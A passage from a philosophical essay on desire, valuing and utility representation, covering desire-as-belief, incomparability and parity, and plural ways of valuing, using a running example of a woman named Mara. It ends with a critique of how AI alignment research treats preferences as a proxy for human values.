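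So whether Invariance is true depends on which scale measures desire. The scale that moves with Mara's expectations seems right for wanting and hoping, since she stops hoping that her brother will move once he has. The fixed scale seems right for her judgement that it is worthwhile for him to live nearby, which needn't change when he moves. Lewis's argument still threatens the view that desires on the fixed scale equal credences in a fixed proposition. Broome's thesis is safe on that scale because it doesn't require the independence that Lewis showed to be unstable.

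Someone who believes in objective values might object that on the moving scale a thing's goodness depends on how probable it is. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the order of the possibilities never changes, only the numbers that represent it. In this example even the gaps are the same in every column, so the three scales differ only in where they put zero. For most purposes the position of zero matters no more than it does in Celsius. But it matters for the simple thesis, which equates desirabilities with credences, because a credence of 0 isn't set by convention.

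Lewis thought that his opponents had to accept Invariance. If we describe a possibility in full detail, including everything that is good in it, then we needn't consult our own opinions about what is good to assess it. He imagined a case in which pain is the only good and everyone is about to suffer horribly for ever. He said that he had to value this case highly, because it is good by its own description, even though he gave it hardly any credence. Bradley and Stefánsson object that so full a description would have to include a verdict on its own goodness. A person can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that there is a further fact about whether it would be good if that were good. Bradley and Christian List have constructed a framework in which only factual propositions can be good, and in which the simple thesis can be satisfied. (Campbell's proof wouldn't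 work in it, because H isn't a factual proposition.)

### The price of the moving scale

Broome's thesis faces a separate problem on the moving scale. When Mara learns that her brother has moved, the desirability of the move falls to 0. But her credences about how good things are *given* that he moves haven't changed. So if the levels of goodness also stay the same, the expected goodness of the move doesn't change, and the two sides of Broome's equation are no longer equal.

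Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by letting the levels change with the person's attitudes. The possibility in which he moves and finds work belongs to level 7 before the news and to level 4 afterwards. With the new levels, the expected goodness of the move is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0, as it should be. This supports Hájek and Pettit's suggestion that what "good" expresses depends on the agent's state of mind, though Bradley and Stefánsson reach it by a different route and use many levels of goodness. They use the same idea to defend a version of desire-as-belief that adds up a person's credences that A is good to each degree.

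The solution is consistent, but it makes "good to degree 4" mean something like "better by 4 than I currently expect", which few people mean when they say how worthwhile something is. Someone who uses the fixed scale for judgements of worth, and accepts that hopes fade once they come true, does not need this solution.

Broome's thesis faces an impossibility result of its own. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis can hold together with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Expected goodness is still compatible with Jeffrey's theory and with Bayesian updating, since Mara's figures on the fixed scale satisfy both whatever she learns about her brother. At least one of the three conditions must therefore require more than these two do. A defender of Broome could reject that condition, though this is a drawback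 if the condition really is reasonable.

### Matching without being the same

Graham Oddie suggested that a person's desires would ideally be in harmony with her beliefs about what is good. If the simple thesis were the only way to describe this harmony, and Lewis's assumptions were true, even the best of us could have to choose between staying in harmony and updating rationally after a single piece of news. Broome's thesis describes the harmony in a way that lets a rational person keep it as she learns.

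But this harmony wouldn't make desiring a thing and believing it good a single attitude. Every version of the thesis is a claim about how much a rational person desires something, and Bradley and Stefánsson stress that a Humean can accept them all, since he can hold that desires and beliefs are separate states which rationality requires to agree. They quote Michael Smith's remark that Humeans need not deny this. In people who aren't fully rational the two disagree, as Mara's do whenever her friends telephone. Even a perfect match would be between desires and judgements of goodness, and if Watson's second thoughts were right, what a person values may be different from both. She could believe that the Icelandic sagas are good, want to read them to exactly that extent, and still not be emotionally invested in them.

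Lewis's argument leaves open the possibility that a rational person's desires follow her expectations of goodness, or at least put things in the same order. He refuted an exact equation, on assumptions that several philosophers have good reasons to reject, and he said himself that he was arguing against only one sort of opponent. It would therefore be equally wrong to conclude from his argument that desires have nothing to do with values.

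We can check whether Mara's desires match her judgements of worth without giving the two columns a common unit. They match if the gaps between the evenings are in the same proportions in both columns. In the worth column, the violin is 6/7 of the way from smoking to the visit. Her desires of 9 for smoking, 4 for the violin and 3 for the visit put the evenings in the reverse order, so they don't match. If she desired them at 1, 4 and 4.5 instead, the violin would be 3/3.5 = 6/7 of the way up, and the columns would agree. She would still have two attitudes to each evening, but nobody could tell them apart by watching what she chose.

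## What if two options cannot be ranked?

All of Mara's utility functions so far have represented complete rankings. The philosopher Joseph Raz described a choice that may not fit into one. Someone could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. But they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly better legal career, with a little more pay, still wouldn't be better than the musical one.

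### The small-improvement argument

If the two careers were equally good, anything better than the legal career would also be better than the musical career. The better-paid legal career is better than the ordinary one, but it isn't better than the musical career. So the legal and musical careers can't be equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), versions of this small-improvement argument about preferences date back to the 1950s.

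No single utility function can reproduce this pattern. Suppose u gives each career a real number. Neither career is better, so u(law) must equal u(music). The better-paid legal career must score higher than law, so it also scores higher than music, even though the person doesn't rank it above music. We could instead score law at 1, music at 2 and better-paid law at 3. This puts the two legal careers in the right order, but it also ranks music above law and better-paid law above music, and the person accepts neither ranking.

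Choosing an option doesn't show that one has ranked it, though theorists have often defended completeness by pointing out that people do choose in the end. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions this defence and lists Savage and Robert Aumann among those who denied that rationality requires completeness. In *Modeling parity and incomparability*, Rabinowicz (2007) distinguishes a person who is indifferent, and so equally ready to take either option, from one who sees reasons on both sides, can't balance them, and picks only because she has to. A small improvement to one option can help to tell these two people apart. If Mara is indifferent between two films, the offer of a free ice cream with one of them should lead her to choose it.

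### Ignorance, incomparability or parity

Perhaps one career is better, or they are exactly equal, and the person doesn't know which. This would explain why a little more pay doesn't help her decide. If she thinks the law might turn out to be much better or much worse for her than music, a few hundred pounds a year won't settle the question.

Ignorance must be part of the explanation in many real cases, since nobody knows at twenty what either life would be like. But it is a less convincing explanation when more information wouldn't help. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), observe that asking experts won't tell us whether music is a higher art than sculpture. And if we want to record what a person values rather than what is good, the explanation also requires her to be ignorant of her own mind. People do misjudge their own sentiments, but it is hard to believe there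 is a hidden fact about exactly how many pounds of extra pay would make her value the law more.

Raz's own explanation is that the careers are incomparable. It is false that either is better and false that they are equal, so she has nothing to discover. This is plausible if there are several basic values and nothing determines exactly how much of one is worth a given amount of another.

Ruth Chang thinks it is too quick to conclude that we can't compare the careers. She compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems more creative, and a small-improvement argument suggests that they aren't equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect can't make two such different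 artists incomparable if they were comparable before. So every sculptor in the series is comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

This argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but we can't conclude that a single grain is a heap. Comparability might gradually disappear along the series of sculptors in the same way. Rabinowicz mentions this objection, and Chang restricts her principle to cases where we balance different respects informally, without a fixed rule.

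Parity is easier to accept if we stop thinking of value as a quantity like length. Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* compares achieving a lifetime goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. The achievement contributes much more to a good life, but it would be absurd to say that it contributes 6.4 times as much. If differences in value can have a size without a unit, two options may also differ in value without either being better.

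### Is "better" just vague?

John Broome thinks we need neither incomparability nor parity, because "better" is vague, like "bald". Suppose we compare the musical career with a series of legal careers, each better than the last. Those at one end are definitely worse than the musical career, and those at the other end are definitely better. For those in the middle, Broome thinks it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that they are better.

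He uses a theory of vagueness on which a vague word has many permissible precise meanings, called sharpenings. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. On every sharpening of "better", either one of the two careers is better or they are equal, but the result differs between sharpenings. But if Raz or Chang is right, it is definitely false that either career is better.

Broome once supported his view with the principle that if A is definitely not better than B, but it isn't definite that B is not better than A, then B is better than A. Luke Elson refuted this principle with a counterexample. Elson prefers large countries to others for his holidays and doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. So Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it isn't definite that France is not better than Ireland. The principle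 then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome now accepts the counterexample, though he calls it highly contrived.

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, Broome relies mainly on a different argument, about a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in wartime France who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to join the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student could leave on Monday by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. On Tuesday he leaves by a more dangerous route, the only one still open, and so ends up with a worse option than one he turned down the day before. If staying and leaving are definitely unranked on both days, it is hard to see what he did wrong. If the ranking is only vague, however, he made at least one wrong choice on every sharpening. Either the safe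 route was better than staying, and he was wrong to stay on Monday, or staying was at least as good as the safe route and therefore better than the dangerous one, and he was wrong to leave on Tuesday. There may be no definite answer as to which choice was wrong.

In the same volume, Chang draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. Someone turns down banking for interior design, then leaves design for a banking job without the year-end bonus she could have had. Chang thinks such choices can be perfectly rational. If one option were always best or tied for best, Chang argues, reason would determine every step of our lives. Hard choices leave people free to change direction, even if they end up with less than they could have had.

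Like Chang, Broome thinks the student is permitted to leave on Tuesday if he regrets having stayed. But Broome thinks the student must have made a mistake somewhere, while Chang thinks he need not have.

Chang also argues that we can settle vague questions by stipulation, but not hard choices. If Jason Statham is a borderline case of baldness, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But a person who arbitrarily declares that banking is better than design hasn't answered her question. Chang argues that high stakes can't be the only reason it still troubles her, because a teacher comparing two very different finger paintings is in the same position, though hardly anything depends on her answer.

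This is a good objection to treating "better" as vague in the way that "bald" is, but it is weaker if the question is what a person *values*. On Bratman's account, to value something is partly to have a policy about how much it will count. If Mara has no policy yet about whether music or family should count for more, adopting one might settle which she values more, even though it couldn't settle which is better.

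### Several utility functions at once

We can still represent an incomplete ranking by numbers if we use more than one utility function. One option ranks above another only if it scores higher on every function in the set.

Mara scored the violin 10 for music and 0 for family, and the visit 0 for music and 8 for family. Suppose that, on reflection, she can't say whether the weights for music and family should be 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.4 and 0.6. A friend now offers to lend her a finer violin for the evening, which raises the violin's score for music to 10.5.

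| Option | Music 0.5, family 0.5 | Music 0.4, family 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Practise the violin | 5 | 4 |
| Practise on the finer violin | 5.25 | 4.2 |
| Visit her brother | 4 | 4.8 |

The finer violin scores higher than the ordinary one in both columns, so it is better. But neither violin is better than the visit, because each scores higher than the visit in one column and lower in the other. Raz's career example has the same pattern, which no single function could reproduce.

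Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, prove that we can represent a ranking of gambles in this way if it meets the standard conditions of expected utility theory other than completeness. The possible prizes must also form a suitable set, but any finite list qualifies. A different set of functions can represent the same ranking. Adding a function with a weight of 0.45 for music would change nothing, because it agrees with the other two whenever they agree with each other. But Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique in a precise sense, much as a single utility function is unique except for its unit and zero.

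With several functions, Mara needs a new rule for choosing, since she can't always pick the option with the highest number. Amartya Sen suggested that it is rational to choose any option if no available alternative is better. This rule allows both the violin and the visit, but it can also allow too much. Suppose Mara could divide the evening between practising and telephoning her brother, which scores 4.3 for both music and family, and so 4.3 in both columns. Sen's rule allows the divided evening because neither the violin nor the visit beats it in both columns, even though in each column one of them does. Rabinowicz suggests allowing an option only if nothing beats it on at least one permissible ranking, which excludes the divided evening.

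Gambles give another reason to exclude the divided evening. If Mara tosses a coin between the violin and the visit, her expected utility is 4.5 in one column and 4.4 in the other. So the toss is better than the divided evening in both columns, although neither the violin nor the visit is. She might object that the divided evening guarantees her some of both values, but as we saw, a weighted sum can't represent that concern.

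### Why not use an interval?

A seemingly simpler approach is to give each evening a range of numbers, such as 4 to 5 for the violin, 4.2 to 5.25 for the finer violin, and 4 to 4.8 for the visit. Joshua Gert proposed a model of this kind, in which the numbers are the strengths of preference that a rational person may have. One option is better than another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. By this rule, the finer violin is not better than the ordinary one, since 4.2 is less than 5.

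Choosing different ranges doesn't solve the problem. Rabinowicz proves this with trips to Australia and South Africa, each with or without a $100 bonus. Mara's evenings have the same structure if her brother might also cook dinner, which makes the visit slightly better but not better than the violin. For Gert's rule to work, the finer violin's range must lie entirely above the violin's, and the range for the visit with dinner must lie entirely above the plain visit's. If the top of the violin's range is at least as high as the top of the plain visit's, the finer violin's range also lies entirely above the plain visit's, so the rule wrongly implies that the finer violin is better than the visit. If the top of the plain visit's range is higher, the range for the visit with dinner lies entirely above the violin's, so the rule wrongly implies that the visit with dinner is better than the violin.

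A weaker rule compares tops with tops and bottoms with bottoms. It can represent these four evenings with suitably chosen ranges, because the tops then work as one utility function and the bottoms as another. But some rankings require at least three functions, so no ranges can represent them, even under the weaker rule. Rabinowicz gives an example from Peter Fishburn, with six options that differ in three good-making features.

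Ranges fail because they describe each option separately. The violin could deserve a score of 5 and the finer violin a score of 4.2, but no single way of weighing music against family gives both scores. A set of functions records which scores go together.

### Preferences that a person may have

Rabinowicz replaces the ranges with the set of all preference orderings that are rationally permissible for someone familiar with the options. These orderings may have gaps, where a person neither prefers either of two options nor is indifferent between them. Because he allows gaps, he can distinguish parity from incomparability, which is impossible with a set of utility functions because each function ranks every pair.

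| Relation between x and y | Rationally permissible attitudes |
|---|---|
| x is better | Only preferring x |
| Equally good | Only indifference |
| On a par | Preferring x and preferring y, perhaps among others |
| Incomparable | Only having no preference and not being indifferent |

There are four possible attitudes to a pair of options (preferring x, preferring y, indifference and a gap), and at least one must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes. Most of them have no ordinary name. For example, if only preferring x and being indifferent are permissible, then x is at least as good as y without being better or equally good. Rabinowicz doesn't claim that all fifteen occur. He thinks the most promising examples of incomparability may be tragic dilemmas, such as when a mother is forced to choose which of her children will live, and it seems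 wrong for her to prefer either child or to be indifferent.

Chang had earlier modelled parity with a set of utility functions, each a legitimate way to evaluate the options. Rabinowicz objects that if two options are on a par, neither is better, so it can't be legitimate to evaluate one as better. His own model avoids this problem because a person can *prefer* one option without judging it better.

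This also allows a distinction between what a person desires and what she values. Rabinowicz quotes Gert's remark that "preference and valuation are not the same thing". Gert thinks that a person's preferences show in what she is disposed to choose, and her valuations in which choices she regards as permissible. Someone may never waver in preferring the clarinet to the law, yet think the opposite preference would have been just as rational. One utility function could then represent her preferences, but representing her values would require a set of orderings.

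### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

Suppose Mara plans to spend the evening with the finer violin. A trader offers her the visit instead, and she accepts because it is no worse. He then offers her the ordinary violin in place of the visit, and she accepts for the same reason. She now has the ordinary violin, although she could have kept the finer one. The student's two choices follow the same pattern.

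When Mara's preferences went in a circle, she preferred each swap that the trader offered. Here she has no preference for either swap, so she may end up worse off but doesn't have to. Gustafsson (2022) nevertheless claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there is a compelling money-pump argument for completeness. He uses a principle of precaution, roughly that a person should avoid a situation in which she might later make herself worse off and can't make herself better off. A critic can reply that Mara needn't avoid the situation if she can refuse the bad swap when it is offered. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false, and that the argument for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

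Mara could also adopt a rule never to choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up the finer violin for the visit, she would refuse to swap the visit for the ordinary violin. If her preferences are transitive and she can always keep what she has, she can follow this rule through any series of swaps without turning down anything she prefers to what she has. Suppose nothing she has turned down so far is better than what she has now. If the trader offers her something better, she can take it, because it can't be worse than an option she turned down. If it were, that option would also be better than what she has now. If the trader's offer isn't better than what she has, she can keep what she has.

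A drawback of the rule is that what Mara may do now depends on what she turned down earlier, so two people with the same values and the same options may have to choose differently. Gustafsson argues in the same book against resolute choice, in which a person sticks to a plan even when she would now prefer to abandon it. Mara's rule is easier to defend than resolute choice, because it doesn't require her to act against a present preference. But it would also have forbidden Sartre's student to leave on Tuesday, when he regretted having stayed and the safe route had closed. It seems too strict to make him stay because he missed the better boat. The rule is more attractive for dealing with a trader who is out to exploit Mara than for guiding a whole life.

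Like the money pump for transitivity, the argument for completeness applies to Mara's choices and not directly to her judgements of worth. She could decide always to choose the violin over a visit, which would make her impossible to exploit, and still not think the violin is better.

### Choosing for someone whose values have gaps

Suppose a friend arranges Mara's evening and knows only that the weight she gives music is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. He can tell that the finer violin is better than the ordinary one. To compare it with the visit, he might use the midpoint, 0.45. The finer violin then gets 4.725 and the visit 4.4, and he has a single number for each evening again.

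Whether he should do this depends on why Mara couldn't rank the two. If she has an exact weight that neither of them knows, 0.45 is a reasonable estimate, and he should replace it if he learns more. If her weights are vague, he has picked one of many equally permissible ways to make them precise. If the two evenings are on a par or incomparable for her, scoring them 4.725 and 4.4 misrepresents her values, because it ranks one above the other and she doesn't.

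## Are there ways of valuing that a ranking leaves out?

Mara gives the visit a 7, but she doesn't give her brother a number. Loving him involves worrying about him, listening to him and staying away when he wants to be alone, and little of this is a matter of wanting more of something. Some philosophers think valuing is often like this. If they are right, even a ranking without gaps may miss much of what a person values.

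The objection has three parts. People value persons and things, whereas a utility function rates outcomes. People also value these in ways that differ in kind and not only in amount. Finally, a ranking doesn't record why one option is above another. The best reply to each is that a ranking only has to reflect the choices that a person's attitudes call for. If Mara's love calls for a visit tonight, the ranking has to put the visit first, but it doesn't have to describe her love.

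### Love, admiration, respect and use

Anderson's *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1995, first published 1993) argues that it makes sense to value different things in fundamentally different ways. She holds that to value something is to have a complex of positive attitudes towards it, with distinct standards for what one notices, feels, considers, wants and does. Parents who love their children, for example, are happy when the children do well and alarmed when they get hurt. They are alert to the children's needs and take their welfare seriously when making plans. Scheffler's account of valuing has similar elements, but Anderson stresses that there are many such complexes of attitudes.

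Each way of valuing has its own standards. Admiration depends on merits, such as a musician's skill and dedication, but parents can love an infant who has no merits yet. We can owe respect to people we neither love nor admire. To use something is to treat it only as a means to one's own ends, which is fine when the thing is a bus but wrong when it is one's brother. If Mara found out that someone else had made her violin teacher's best recording, it would make sense for her to admire the teacher less. Finding out that her brother was a worse guitarist than she had thought would give her no reason to love him less.

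Some reasons for having an attitude have nothing to do with whether its object merits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* points out that a reward for desiring something doesn't show that the thing is desirable. If an uncle paid Mara to admire his dreadful playing one evening, she would have a reason to try, but the playing would be no more admirable. She might even rank the evening quite high, but her ranking wouldn't show whether this was because of the music or the money.

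### Promoting a value and honouring it

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argued against what he called the teleological view of value. On this view, only states of affairs have value, and the only appropriate response to their value is to promote it, by bringing them about or keeping them in existence. *Value and Friendship* (Hurka 2006) explains that Scanlon finds this plausible for pleasure and pain but not for friendship. Someone who values friendship sees reasons "first and foremost" to be a good friend, by being loyal, staying in touch and caring about her friends' interests. Her reasons to make new friends and to encourage friendships among other people are secondary. If she betrayed one friend to gain several new ones, we wouldn't say this showed how much she valued friendship.

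Pettit (1991), in *Consequentialism*, distinguished promoting a value from honouring it. Someone who promotes honesty would tell a lie if it led a dozen other people to stop lying, while someone who honours honesty wouldn't lie, whatever the others did.

A ranking of outcomes may be able to represent a person who honours a value as well as one who promotes it. Pettit (2024), in *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, argues that honouring a value amounts to promoting a different good, one that is relative to the agent. A person who honours respect is in effect promoting the respect she herself shows, not respect overall. Pettit sees honouring as a departure from consequentialism because consequentialism, in his sense, gives everyone the same aim. But a utility function for Mara alone can rate her own lies as worse than other people's, as we saw when she refused to kill one person to prevent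 five killings.

Hurka gives a more detailed reply. He thinks friendship consists mainly of appropriate attitudes to the good and bad things in a friend's life, such as wanting the friend to be happy. On his view, a friend's happiness has more value from Mara's point of view than a stranger's does, because Mara and the friend share a history. He also thinks an attitude has less value than the thing it is about, perhaps a quarter as much.

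Suppose a friend's happiness is worth 8 from Mara's point of view and a stranger's is worth 2. One stranger's friendly concern for another's happiness is then worth a quarter of 2, or 0.5. If Mara could inspire such concern among strangers only by ruining her friend's happiness, she would have to inspire it in more than sixteen cases to outweigh the loss. So a person who promotes value can agree with Scanlon that it is wrong to sacrifice a friend for a few new friendships.

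But seventeen cases would be enough, and Scanlon's supporters may think that no number would be. Hurka accepts that the priority isn't absolute, and that one might pass up a slight increase in a friend's happiness to encourage valuable friendships elsewhere. He also allows for constraints against lying to or cheating a friend that don't derive from the value of any outcome. He thinks the teleological view may well be false for other reasons, and claims only that friendship doesn't refute it.

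*Consequentialist Friendship and Quasi-instrumental Goods* (2002) makes a different criticism, arguing that consequentialists must act as if they valued their friends as mere instruments, even when love motivates them. For example, suppose a friend comes to see Mara every week but would drop her as soon as he found a better use for his evenings. Pettit answers part of this worry. According to *The Robust Demands of the Good*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of his later books, he thinks that what we value in someone's friendship is a disposition that would survive changes in the situation. Two visits can therefore go exactly alike and still differ in value, because one visitor would have stayed at home if it had rained. A ranking can reflect this difference only if the outcomes include what people would have done as well as what they did.

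### Valuing a person and rating an evening

Anderson also thinks the teleological view gets the order of explanation wrong. *Making Sense of Value* (Piper 1996) quotes her claim that it makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things involved in them. If Mara didn't care about her brother, she would have little reason to value an evening at his flat.

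This seems right, but Mara can still rank her evenings. She puts the visit first because she loves her brother, and a utility function can represent that ranking whatever her reason for it. We just can't read the 7 as a measure of how much she values *him*. If he moved to Australia, she might rank a visit below an evening with the violin because of the flight, even though she loved him as much as ever.

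Mara can also rate outcomes without treating her brother as replaceable. Suppose she meets a man who is just as funny as her brother and just as glad of her company. She would still prefer an evening with her brother, though she would be indifferent if she cared only about having a pleasant evening with someone of that sort. Her ranking can show this preference as long as it treats evenings with the two men as separate options. Hurka's account explains why she distinguishes between them, since she shares a history only with her brother.

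People can also value things because of other people. Anderson describes someone who treasures an ugly, useless present because a person she loves gave it to her. If she and the giver became enemies, it would make sense for her to stop cherishing it. The present would then fall in her ranking, though it had not changed. A ranking made after the quarrel would be accurate, but nobody could have used the earlier ranking to predict the change without knowing why she treasured the present.

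### Can one scale hold different kinds of attitude?

In Mara's table, an evening with someone she loves gets 7 and an evening with music she reveres gets 6. These are ratings of the evenings only. They don't show whether one attitude or several produced them, so the higher number doesn't mean that her love is a slightly larger amount of reverence.

Different attitudes also often lead to different choices, and a ranking can reflect those differences. Suppose Mara's brother asks her not to come tonight. Love may still make her want to visit him, but respect for him requires her to stay at home. If we score actions in particular situations, visiting can rank above the violin on most evenings and below it on this one.

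But much of valuing isn't choosing. If Mara's brother fell ill, part of loving him would be feeling alarm that she didn't choose to feel. Two sisters could rank their options identically and make the same sacrifices for him, even if one acted out of love and the other only from a sense of duty.

Such differences may not always show in behaviour. Anderson comes close to denying this, because she holds that a person can value something in a particular way only by taking part in a social practice with norms for expressing it. Piper objects that this rules out concealed and inarticulate valuing. She describes a television commercial in which a man gives a woman a small box over a candlelit dinner. The woman seems to expect a ring, but the box contains a ceramic pin with a clown's face on it. He clearly meant to show how much he values her, even if he lacked the social resources to do it. Piper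 accepts a natural link between valuing and action, but not a necessary one. Her view is more plausible, and it implies that a perfect record of someone's conduct could still omit some of what she values.

Anderson also distinguishes weak from strong valuing. A person who stopped caring about physical comfort might be odd, but one who stopped caring about integrity would see herself as base. Mara might lose interest in the violin without thinking less of herself, but she would be ashamed to lose interest in her brother. The 6 and the 7 don't reflect this difference. But she could also rank the ways she might change, as Sen suggested, and put losing interest in the violin far above losing her concern for her brother. Anderson herself says that people express their ideals in desires about their own desires.

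Another way to keep everything on one scale is to include the attitudes in the outcomes. Pettit counts among an act's consequences the love a person gives when she acts out of loving care, and the respect she gives when she acts out of a respectful attitude. A loving visit and a dutiful one would then be different outcomes, and Mara could score the first higher. But she can't simply choose the loving visit, because whether she goes lovingly depends on what she already feels. So although the higher score represents what she values, it may make no difference to what she should do tonight.

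### Mara and Ines

Mara's friend Ines also has a brother across town, plays the violin and has stopped smoking. Both women assign 7 to visiting their brother, 6 to playing the violin and 0 to smoking, and they rank every gamble among the three the same way. But Mara visits her brother because he is lonely, while Ines visits hers because he cooks well and his flat is quiet. Mara plays the violin because she loves the music, and Ines plays because she is preparing for an audition.

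Now suppose each brother breaks his wrist, so he can't cook and is miserable. Or suppose the orchestra cancels its auditions. The scores might change as follows.

| Situation | Mara: visit | Mara: violin | Ines: visit | Ines: violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Her brother has broken his wrist | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| The orchestra has cancelled its auditions | 7 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

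A friend who knew only the scores for ordinary evenings would have to send both women across town after the accidents. If he also knew their reasons, he could guess that Ines would rather stay at home and practise.

One could correctly reply that the two women never had the same ranking, because a full ranking includes visiting one's brother when he has a broken wrist, and they rank that differently. Any difference in reasons that would ever affect a choice therefore shows up somewhere in a full ranking of actions in situations. But nobody has written out such a ranking. Anyone who wants to represent Mara's values has to start with a few comparisons and extend them to cases she hasn't considered, and her reasons are the best guide for doing that. Mara has to do the same when something new happens to her.

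Some differences in reasons may never affect a choice. Hurka mentions the objection that his account fails to connect loyalty with friendship in the right way. Scanlon holds that the reasons to care about a friend's happiness follow from the value of the friendship, while Hurka holds that her happiness matters first and that friendship is valuable as a response to it. Two people could disagree about this and still agree about what to do in every situation. A utility function couldn't record their disagreement, but Dietrich and List's reasons structures could, because they list the properties that count.

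Scanlon's buck-passing account of value also starts from reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that to be good is to have other properties that provide reasons to respond to a thing in some way, and that being good is not itself such a reason. If so, Mara's reason to visit her brother is that he is lonely, and the visit's value of 7 only sums up reasons she already has. The number can still serve as a summary, but it can't replace the list of reasons when her circumstances change.

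### Preferences as a stand-in for values

This loss of reasons matters for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act reliably according to people's values. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a system's answers. Researchers fit a scoring function to the comparisons and train the system to give answers that score highly.

To infer such scores from choices, researchers often assume that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 1 and Mara's choices follow her scores for worth, she chooses the visit over the violin with a probability of e⁷ / (e⁷ + e⁶), or about 73%. The probability for Ines is also about 73%. Watching them on more of their ordinary evenings would make the estimate more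 precise but wouldn't reveal any difference between them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the concept of preference is too thin to capture what people value. However we define it, a preference only places one option above another. Thick concepts such as beauty, humour and health describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Unless we know the reasons for someone's preferences, they argue, we are unlikely to extend those preferences to new options in ways that she would endorse. They add that a long list of comparisons between possible courses of events would take up enormous space and give little guidance in new situations.

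Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider the reply that one could keep the utility function and give it better inputs. Qualities such as helpfulness would become features of an option, and the function would combine them into an overall rating, weighting them as it did music and family. If the features of a visit included how lonely the brother is and how well he can cook, different weights would distinguish Mara from Ines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this reply but don't think it is enough. Using a utility function means assuming that people can always trade one value off against another, and the function contains no justification for the trade-offs they do make.

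They also worry that treating values as features oversimplifies them. Judging whether a research paper is novel requires comparing it with what is already known in the field, and judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person was trying to achieve. This seems to be an objection to crude features more than to numbers, since a program could make these judgments and then produce a score. A more serious problem is that the weights leave out people's justifications. Two people may give helpfulness the same weight for different reasons, and then change that weight in different ways when they learn something new.

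Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. Mara would first evaluate her evenings by each of her values separately. She would then commensurate the values, which means weighing them against each other in a way that suits the context. She might have a justification for how she weighs them, and she might leave some evenings unranked. Finally, she would decide. The researchers don't claim that people go through every stage each time, because habits can take over. The model still uses scores or rankings, but it keeps the separate evaluations that a single utility would hide.

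Those evaluations may be hard to identify. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that people's decisions alone might reveal too little about their evaluative concepts. They suggest that language models could help, because these models learn from human writing how people use words such as "helpful".

### How 94 papers treat values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, examined how common it is to use preferences as a proxy for values. They started from four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They kept 94 in which values were a central topic, and two of the researchers annotated each one.

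They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, although 90% treated values as measurable. Most (82%) used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. Some form of utility maximisation appeared in 87%, and 91% didn't specify which group's values they meant.

These percentages are less reliable than the reported agreement rate suggests. Smart and colleagues report that the annotators agreed about 85% of the time overall, but the fifteen agreement rates in their table average about 70%. The annotators agreed around 85% of the time on preferences and utility maximisation, about 75% on whether a paper defined value, and only 53% on whether its conception of value was thin or thick.

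The choice of papers also made the result likely. Papers that cite well-known work on learning from human preferences will often use preferences themselves, and Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent to the method. Other researchers do define values, but in papers too recent for the sample. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, did so with their groundings and value systems.

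Someone can adopt this framework without believing that values are individual, rational, static, abstract and ultimately of one kind, although Smart and colleagues also argue that these beliefs are the minimum it requires. Mara's utilities can sum up her concern for both music and family, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't require her to have only one value or to rank her evenings the same way next year. They do require a complete ranking, which is a substantial but different assumption.

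A more useful part of their argument draws on the anthropologist David Graeber. He distinguished values, meaning people's ideas of what is ultimately good or proper, from economic value, meaning how much people desire a thing, as measured by what they would give up for it. This is close to the difference between Mara's two columns. When someone picks one of two answers from an AI system, her choice doesn't show whether she liked the answer or thought it was good.

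Some of the researchers whose papers Smart and colleagues reviewed never claimed to capture human values in general. Smart and colleagues quote an acknowledgement in one of their four starting papers that its method aligns a model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the research team's own labellers and researchers. Another paper in the sample rests on the assumption that a system can be made safe enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the hard philosophical questions about values. This is reasonable if the system only has to answer as its raters would on questions like the ones they saw. On very different questions, its designers have to extrapolate from the raters' choices, and they can't tell from the scores alone whether those raters were more like Mara or more like Ines.

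## Do people evaluate options on a single scale?

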